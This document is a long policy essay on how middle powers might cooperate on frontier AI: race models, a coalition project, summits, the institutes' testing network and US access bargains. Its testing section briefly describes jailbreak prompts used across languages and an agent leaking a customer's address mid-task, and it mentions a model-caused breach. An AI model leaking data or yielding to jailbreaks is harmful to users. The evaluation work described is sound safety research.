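Brookings suggests a cheaper kind of pooling, in which middle powers commit to buying AI from one another's companies. The companies would gain dependable customers and useful data, and no government would have to risk its money on a single laboratory. This would probably not produce a frontier model, but governments could start much sooner.

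### How one more competitor affects a race

According to Leicht, safety advocates have been reluctant to support European frontier models partly because such models would add another competitor to the AI race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) offers a simple way to test that worry.

In their model, $n$ teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The larger $\mu$ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by skipping precautions. When $\mu$ is small, a careless team can easily beat a more capable one.

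The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at $1-e$, where $e$ ("enmity") is how much the team minds a rival's success. At $e=0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e=1$ it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. They are then all in the same position and choose the same $s$, so each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of losing is worth $s-s(1-e)=se$ to it, so it can expect to gain $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also adds $\varepsilon$ to the chance of disaster, but only if this team wins, so the expected cost is $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals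 the cost:

$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad s=\min\left(1,\frac{\mu}{ne}\right)$$

The minimum keeps safety, $s$, from exceeding 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result. The risk of disaster is $1-s$. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team's chance of winning falls, while the advantage of cutting a corner stays the same. A team that is less likely to win is also less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, so it has less reason to be careful.

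With $\mu=1$ and $e=1$, each team chooses a safety level of one half when there are two teams and one third when there are three, so adding the third team raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent. At $e=0.5$, two teams take every precaution, and adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33 per cent.

These examples may overstate how much risk a new project would add, because more than two developers are already racing. With five teams and $e=1$, the risk is 80 per cent, and a sixth team raises it to 83 per cent.

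A joint project could also change how much the competitors mind losing. If a third team joined but enmity fell from 1 to two-thirds, the risk would stay at 50 per cent. Enmity might fall if the coalition shared its safety research and promised other countries access to its models. But it would rise if the American government saw the project as hostile, which it might, particularly if the coalition was threatening America's chip supplies.

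### Laggards, mergers and later models

The calculation above gives every team the same chance of winning, which a new laboratory in Europe would not have. Armstrong and colleagues also model the case where all the teams know one another's capabilities, which is closer to an industry with public benchmarks. The leader then bases its safety level on its lead over the second team, and teams further back make no difference. A coalition in sixth place would not make OpenAI or Google less careful, but it would start to if it caught up, as its founders intend.

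In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, but real laboratories can do harm without winning, as the Medicare breach showed. Laggards may also take more risks. The model predicts that weaker teams will take fewer precautions when each team knows only its own capability. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) likewise found that participants who were losing a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A game is weak evidence about a government laboratory. But Leicht expects his project to take about two years to deploy a frontier model, and during that time it would be behind and under pressure to show results.

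Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, because fewer teams usually means less risk, but they do not model a merger. Adding a team can sometimes lower the risk, if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than caution. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from 3 to 1.6 per cent, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that skimped on safety. If Leicht's project absorbed Mistral and Cohere, it would replace several weak competitors with one strong one, and the model does not show whether that would be safer.

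The model also leaves out sabotage. *AI Sovereignty* covers attempts by rival states to damage or restrict each other's chips, electricity, water and skilled labour. A joint project with large data centres in several countries would be exposed to all of these.

In later models, developers choose how fast to work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), every laboratory adds to the danger, and each gains commercially from finishing early. With illustrative figures, the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two laboratories, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Gan took the 75 per cent from an existing scenario, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact numbers. In the three-laboratory case, a common limit on research would lengthen the most dangerous stage of development from 18 months to 69 and reduce the risk to 6 per cent.

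Gan's results also cast doubt on the hope that a careful project would lead by example. If one of the three laboratories in the model slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only partway to it, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. A coalition project would add a laboratory rather than slow an existing one, so it might not reduce the risk even that much. According to the blueprint, responsible practice would spread because laboratories compete for researchers who care about it. Gan does not model this effect.

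Safety spending alone has a limited effect in Gan's model too. If every laboratory had to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety instead of 5, they would all race faster and the risk would still be 54 per cent. Openness would have a larger effect, because if every laboratory published its discoveries about capability immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. The blueprint suggests sharing findings among members, which would not slow their rivals in this way.

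*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a somewhat more hopeful conclusion. It finds that two evenly matched, profit-seeking firms can both choose to pause, without a government telling them to, while their AI models are only a little more capable than safety research can handle. Once that gap passes a certain point, the firms race. The analysis covers only two firms, so it does not show whether they would still pause if a third entered.

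### The danger of a single winner

Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning implies that a team with no rivals would take every precaution, because it would have nobody to beat. Their model makes a monopoly look perfectly safe only because it omits what the winner does with its power.

Middle powers have good reason to care about what might follow if the United States acquired very powerful AI well before anyone else. Some writers expect that it would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get its way in every field indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers this scenario and how the US government could reassure other countries, for example by writing respect for their sovereignty into the rules its models follow, or by using hardware to keep models from having certain capabilities.

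Forethought's newsletter gives middle powers similar advice. It argues that they are unlikely to catch up with the United States and should not develop frontier AI themselves. It recommends that they instead secure access to American models, build up industries that AI will need, such as robotics and batteries, and try to ensure that a future superintelligence refuses to crush them.

In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such assurances lower enmity, because a country that expects decent treatment from the winner has less reason to race. But they are hard to make believable. Another government would need to inspect the American model and know that nobody had later replaced it. One idea in the newsletter is to put American data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as in space, so that other countries could punish a broken promise. The US government would be unlikely to agree.

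### One Western project or several

Democracies face a similar choice between merging their frontier developers into one project and keeping several, perhaps including one that middle powers own.

A single Western project could pause for testing without falling behind another Western company. Governments would also have fewer sites to protect from spies, although one theft could expose everything. With several projects, a customer turned away by one developer can go to another, and companies have a reason to expose one another's failures. A few people would also find it harder to gain exclusive access to the best AI, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as one of the conditions for a coup.

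The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. Competition helped Europeans when OpenAI stood in for Anthropic, but it also helped the Pentagon replace Anthropic. Having several developers also doesn't protect allies from Washington while all the leading Western ones are American. A middle-power project would add one team to the race, and the number of teams matters most for racing. But it would also put a frontier model outside the control of both Washington and Beijing, which could help prevent abuse, since that depends most on the number of independent governments.

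In theory, an international monopoly could avoid both problems by putting all advanced research under shared control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares this idea with the 1946 American proposals for international control of atomic energy and predicts that it would meet some of the same obstacles.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes spreading ownership through the stock market instead. Investors around the world could buy shares in a leading AI company, and legal measures would discourage any government from seizing it. But the company would still have to obey its host country, which could block its products or halt its research. Foreign shareholders would receive some of the profits, but they could not have prevented the June cut-off.

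Joint ownership by governments offers a stronger check if the members can use it. The blueprint points out that countries with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. But both the blueprint and Leicht would give the project's leaders wide freedom so that they can move quickly, which makes it harder for any member to prevent abuse. If any two or three members could suspend a release until independent testers had examined the model, members would regain some control without having to decide unanimously.

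### Whether safety advocates should argue from national interests

Leicht thinks that safety advocates in middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese developers build AI. If a foreign rule becomes expensive, a developer can ask Washington to intervene. Public campaigns for such rules have also led many Americans to associate safety with European interference. He also argues that advocates who ask a government to use its limited influence for the world's benefit lose their credibility as advisers on its own defence and economy.

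He proposes that they work on harms that middle powers may suffer first. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have prepared badly, so those countries need technology that strengthens their defences. If AI shifts income from local workers to American companies, the US government can tax and redistribute the profits, but other governments mostly cannot. Desperate countries may also go to war or cut off chip supplies, which would make developing advanced AI more dangerous for everyone.

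This advice is sound for misuse, but national defences can do little about a superintelligence that a foreign laboratory cannot control. If middle powers concentrate on protecting themselves, they leave the United States, China and the AI companies to prevent such failures.

Bengio argues that middle powers can have more influence by acting together. In a video address to the Ottawa meeting, he said that Canada had a lot to lose if others used advanced AI unsafely, maliciously or to dominate the country economically, and that it should work with its allies on a safer course. An adviser at the meeting said that if Carney alone called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", and that this was why a coalition was needed. Another participant reported hearing from employees of frontier companies that they wanted middle powers to act because they did not trust the US government to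 do so. This account is second-hand, and anonymous because BetaKit attended under a rule against naming speakers, so it is weak evidence of how common the view is.

The EU's AI Act has not yet shown whether foreign rules can work. So far the Commission has only asked developers for information, and Leicht expects enforcement to fail once it becomes costly for them.

Bengio and Leicht agree on more than this dispute suggests. The blueprint Bengio helped write already appeals to national interests. Its opening statement promises sovereignty, democratic values, economic growth, innovation and national security, and leaves out safety. Leicht accepts that middle powers might regain influence over AI development if they first became strong enough to be a third centre of power. They differ mainly over whether safety should be part of the coalition's purpose from the start. If safety is added later,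 governments that have already spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a frontier model will be reluctant to give anyone the power to stop it.

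## AI summits and the network of national safety institutes

Governments can also cooperate on AI safety without owning a model together. Since 2023 they have discussed the risks at a series of summits, and ten testing bodies have formed an international network. The summits have produced promises but no binding rules, and since 2025 more of their agenda has gone to investment and access to American models.

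### What governments agreed

| Meeting | Safety | Investment, access and sovereignty |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China, recognise a risk of catastrophic harm and agree to study it together | Britain raises its budget for public AI supercomputers to £300 million |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies promise to publish safety frameworks and to stop work on a model if they cannot keep its risks within limits; ten countries and the EU agree to link their safety institutes | No comparable announcement |
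| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries sign a general statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI; the US and Britain refuse | France announces €109 billion of investment, and the EU a plan to raise €200 billion |
| Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the US and China, endorse voluntary initiatives | Two Indian conglomerates each plan to spend about $100 billion on data centres |
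| Évian (G7), June 2026 | Leaders ask finance officials and cyber experts to study the risks | Leaders discuss access to American models for "trusted partners" |
| Geneva (UN), July 2026 | Governments discuss a scientific panel's first report | Governments rank help with building their own capacity first |
| Paris, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies promise common testing, incident reporting and ways to shut models down | Nothing specific |

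The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) has one paragraph on frontier AI. In it, the leaders ask their cyber experts to share more information "as appropriate", but they do not mention testing models before release. The G7 Research Group, which tracks the leaders' promises, found that a smaller share of them dealt with digital matters at Évian than before, but thought the substance of the digital promises more than made up for this. That seems generous. The leaders held their first working session with the heads of AI companies, but it produced no binding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

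The UN has set up a panel of scientists, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, to assess the evidence on AI, and a meeting called the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss policy. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) summarises a July workshop at which several participants saw the Dialogue as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting.

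On 23 September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for international safeguards, as Borenstein and Peltzer (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI "with new global governance structure". A year earlier, more than 200 public figures had asked governments to agree binding limits on AI by the end of 2026. Four months before that deadline, no such agreement existed, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

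The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government.nl, 2026) contains the most detailed promises since Seoul. Developers commit to being able to shut down their models during training and internal use as well as after release, which covers experimental models like the one behind the Medicare breach. The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

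The wording gives companies considerable discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories see value only in "exploring" whether a new mechanism for reporting incidents would help. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not, and neither did the United States, China or the EU as a body.

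### Whether sovereignty pushed safety aside

The IAPP (2025), a professional association for people who work on privacy and AI governance, reported that cooperation on safety had slowed as many countries turned to competition and innovation. The summits up to mid-2026 fit that description, since safety promises became vaguer after Seoul while the sums of money grew.

But the order of events doesn't prove that a wish for sovereignty caused the change. Between Seoul and the first Paris summit, the United States elected a president who sees regulation mainly as an obstacle. His government opposes global rules because it wants to keep America's lead. Frazier warns about this kind of competition between states, but it has little to do with a dependent country wanting an alternative to American suppliers.

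The participants also changed. Britain invited 28 countries to a meeting about catastrophic risk, whereas the UN consulted governments of all kinds. Brookings reports that governments in those consultations ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. Many of these governments were not at Bletchley, so their answers do not show that they have come to care less about safety.

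The evidence is better for a narrower claim, that dependence on foreign AI can weaken safety policy. Chatham House finds that middle powers have become less willing to adopt strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology. A government that fears losing American models has a reason not to annoy the companies that supply them or the United States. A country with more alternatives might be more willing to regulate.

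The June 2026 workshop held by Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment found that debates about sovereignty rarely centre on catastrophic risk, and that many governments regard such risks as remote compared with their economic problems. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance reports that for poorer countries, the most visible AI risks include the loss of informal jobs and lower pay for work in global supply chains. The program thinks this could change as powerful models spread and failures cross borders, because protecting the world and protecting a country's own hospitals would then require much the same measures.

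Australia has already given safety a larger place in its plans, following the Medicare breach. France also shifted toward safety. It hosted the February 2025 summit, which became known for its investment announcements, and its president signed the November 2026 declaration, which deals almost entirely with safety. France was still interested in sovereignty, but incidents over the summer had made the danger harder to ignore. Investment and access displaced safety on the agenda for more than a year, but governments returned to it once they had specific dangers to worry about.

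### The United States and China

Chatham House doubts that either leading AI power will accept an enforceable agreement under present conditions. The US can regulate its own companies, so it gains little from letting others constrain them. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods.

GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, is more hopeful. It lists four dangers that appear in the policies of very different governments: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control. South Korean and Chinese documents single out models trained with roughly $10^{26}$ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Several governments want developers to test for dangerous abilities before release. The article recommends that companies report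 serious incidents within about 72 hours.

Similar national rules would make an agreement quicker to write, but they are not an agreement themselves, because no country has promised another anything and nobody checks whether a rival follows its own rules. Borenstein and Peltzer report that the two governments have also discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. This is a realistic first step because it avoids both of Chatham House's objections. China would not have to show anyone its weights, and American companies would face no new limits. Its weakness is that each side would decide for itself which incidents to report.

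The US and China are each building their own groups. In June, 34 countries joined the US in a statement that favoured AI growth, at a meeting of Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed China's agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Workshop participants told Brookings that it offered few clear commitments.

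The EU joined Pax Silica at the June meeting. Bertuzzi reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that Brussels had been preparing to join when Washington cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, and the order was still in force at the time of the meeting. The cutoff evidently did not end Europe's interest in an American partnership. According to Brookings, many of the group's members now want reassurance that they will keep their access to frontier models.

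*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues for many overlapping groups rather than a single world authority for AI, because one group can make progress when another is stuck. This has worked for technical testing, which continued while the summits lost focus. It helps less with reaching an agreement on catastrophic risk if the groups that matter most do not overlap.

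### What the institutes' network can do

The network dates from November 2024. Its members come from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China is not a member, although its developers publish the strongest downloadable models.

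The network was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The US had removed "safety" from its institute's name six months earlier, so the change probably also made it easier for the Americans to stay.

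The network cannot make a company hand over a model or delay a release. Its members get access through their own arrangements with developers or, in the EU's case, through the AI Act. Together they can agree on how to test models. In July 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose a benchmark, keep records and make results comparable. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. A tester who gives a model poor tools or too few attempts will conclude that it is safer than it is.

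Individual members have written about problems that every institute faces. Canada's institute wants evaluators to explain their aims and methods fully but withhold details that would help an attacker, such as successful jailbreaks. France's institute advises those with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision.

### Two joint tests

The network's second joint exercise tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The testers examined two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated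 more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, other crime and intellectual property, along with jailbreaks. Another language model marked the answers, and people also reviewed them.

The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the differences depended on the type of harm. The reliability of the automatic marking also varied by language. The testers concluded that prompts need cultural as well as literal translation. For example, a Kiswahili request for help forging an American green card would test very little if the relevant document is a Kenyan identity card.

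The unreliable marking matters because developers now use language models, which are faster and cheaper than people, to mark most large safety tests. If the language model marks Telugu answers wrongly, a company can test its product in Telugu, get a good score and release a model that gives dangerous answers, so someone who reads Telugu has to check the marking.

A third exercise, in 2025, dealt with AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists its subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Singapore's institute led the work on leaks and fraud, and Britain's led the work on cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

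The testers ran open and closed models on existing public benchmarks but were more interested in the method than the scores. An agent is harder to test than a chatbot because it takes many steps. It might complete a customer's refund correctly but send the customer's address to a stranger along the way, so a test that checks only the final result would pass it. Laboratories also give agents different tools and time limits, which can change the outcome. If two institutes get different scores for the same model, they need to know whether the model or the set-up is responsible.

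It is less clear whether the national bodies found failures that one tester would have missed, because neither exercise compared the group's results with those of a single institute working alone. A large company could hire speakers of all ten languages. The American institute CAISI, working alone, found that a Kimi model repeated Chinese Communist Party positions far more often in Chinese than in English. The joint exercises are better evidence for the need for local knowledge than for the need for separate national institutes. But developers often neglect smaller languages. The main multilingual safety test of the first Apertus model left out all four of Switzerland's national languages. Kenya's government has more reason than a company in California to make sure that someone tests models in Kiswahili.

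The exercises had little chance of stopping a dangerous release, because both models in the language test were already public. The United States also took part less over time. It joined Britain and Singapore in the network's first exercise, on Meta's Llama 3.1, in November 2024. It was not among the nine members that contributed to the language test, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, and it did not take part in the agent test either. CAISI still works with Britain's AISI, as their joint report on Kimi K3 shows, but the other members do not benefit from such work until the two publish it.

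### A US-led coalition and assured access

At lunch on the last day of the Évian summit, five days after Washington cut off Fable 5, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI standards. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted the coalition to cover "structured access" to frontier models and trade in chips, and to exclude China. Canada supported the idea. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the other leaders in the room accepted that the US could lead, but his company would benefit from their agreement. The leaders also discussed the "trusted partners" scheme, which techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports could include companies as well as countries.

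The companies offered to share the work of setting standards with governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and the standards are enforceable. Without those conditions, the companies would be writing rules for their own products and could ignore them without penalty.

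Leaving out China makes sense if the purpose is to share chips and hacking models among allies, but not if it is to prevent a catastrophe, which could also start in a Chinese laboratory. Amodei seems to accept this distinction. At the Security Council in September, he also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

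Stanford's program describes a more direct bargain. The US would guarantee a country access to frontier models in return for commitments on safety and security, such as protecting the models from theft, investigating misuse and reporting accidents.

The partner would take the greater risk. Washington could cut it off within hours if it broke its commitments, but if Washington broke its promise, the partner would lose the models at once and could respond only by withholding something the Americans needed. The program therefore thinks the bargain would work best for countries with something to offer, such as India with its data or Brazil with its energy. It is unclear how a country without such assets could hold Washington to its word. Many governments also doubt that the US is a reliable long-term partner, and the June order gave them a strong reason to.

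A guarantee without exceptions would be bad for safety, because someone must be able to stop a model that proves dangerous. The agreement could let Washington suspend access immediately but require it to restore access after, say, ten days unless testers from both countries confirmed the danger. This rule would have shortened the 18-day cut-off in June if foreign testers had agreed with Anthropic that the weakness was minor. Washington would have to let foreign testers judge its reasons, which it has shown no sign of wanting to do.

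The partner's commitments might also be half-hearted. A government that signs only to get the model has little reason to spend money on preventing disasters it considers unlikely. It might take reporting duties more seriously if they also covered fraud against its own citizens.

Washington can't wait long to make such offers. Its promise is valuable only while American models are clearly better than those anyone can download, and AISI estimated that gap at four to seven months for hacking. Stanford's program expects some countries to want frontier models for a few demanding tasks even if open models are good enough for the rest. But as the gap narrows, fewer countries will accept conditions in exchange for access.

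### An American promise of restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* deals with a more extreme danger. If the US seemed close to building an AI that would let it dominate every other state, a nuclear-armed rival might attack first to prevent this. The paper examines how the US could promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained the power to do so. The US would make this promise for its own benefit, since even a war it was likely to win would do it enormous damage.

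A simple calculation shows what the promise has to achieve. Let $p$ be the chance, in the rival's view, that the US gains such power, and $q$ the chance that it would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. If that outcome would cost the rival $L$ and a war that prevented it would cost $W$, the rival has a reason to attack when

$$p\,q > \frac{W}{L}$$

Suppose that war would be a quarter as bad as losing independence, so the right-hand side is 0.25. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0.6$, the product is 0.3 and the rival attacks. If American promises lowered $q$ to 0.4, the product would fall to 0.2 and the rival would not attack. The US can therefore prevent an attack without fully convincing the rival. This is why *Demonstrating Restraint* considers the strategy more feasible when rivals are unsure about American capabilities and intentions, as they are today.

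It is hard to make the promise believable for two reasons. First, a penalty that deters the US now may not deter it later. Suppose a president publicly vows to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the vow would damage America's reputation. States normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate next time, but a country that dominated all the others would not need their cooperation. American voters might not object to the broken vow either if they gained from it.

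The other reason is that intentions change. A rival may believe the current president and still fear the next one, or fear what absolute power would do to either. American policy on chip exports changed completely within five months in 2025, which shows how little one administration can promise on behalf of another.

The rival has to trust the US far more than the US has to trust the rival. The US would know immediately if the rival broke the understanding by attacking, and could retaliate, but nobody could punish the US for breaking it after gaining overwhelming power. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore also considers "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the US to threaten others in this way. Such a guarantee would not depend on anyone's good intentions, but rivals would need a way to check that it was real.

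Smaller steps could help in the meantime, since a record of restraint makes later promises more believable. The June cut-off damaged that record, even among allies. Publishing rules for future cut-offs would begin to repair it.

### What a state needs of its own

A country doesn't need its own AI to sign an agreement. Sierra Leone and Bahrain signed the Paris Declaration alongside Britain and Japan, and Kenya takes part in the network's tests.

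Countries need more than pledges to know whether others are keeping their word. At a meeting during the Delhi summit, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI rules to the distances that airports keep between aircraft, which authorities set only after long research and testing. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that she wants small states to invest in such testing even though they cannot dictate how foreign companies build AI. Her Malaysian counterpart, Gobind Singh Deo, warned that standards have no effect without an agency to enforce them.

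Testing frontier models is expensive, but less so than building them. Chatham House points out that the £100 million Britain committed to its institute, AISI, over two years is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week. AISI could still assess Mythos Preview by itself on that budget. Smaller countries can share the cost through the network, each contributing what it knows best, though they would depend on AISI or CAISI for the hardest tests. They would also need access to the models, which expertise doesn't guarantee.

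Enforcement requires the power to punish violations. The EU has a large market, the Netherlands makes essential chipmaking machines, and the US and China have legal authority over the leading developers. None of these powers comes from owning a national language model. But a country with its own frontier model would be less afraid of losing access if it penalised a foreign supplier. It could also offer to limit its own research in negotiations, which the other side would want.

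Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 will test how much a country can achieve with technical skill but little leverage over other countries. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the UN Security Council that he wants a single set of global safety standards. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the support of the US and China. British testers could help write the standards and check models against them, but Britain has little it could withhold from the US or China if either refuses to take part.
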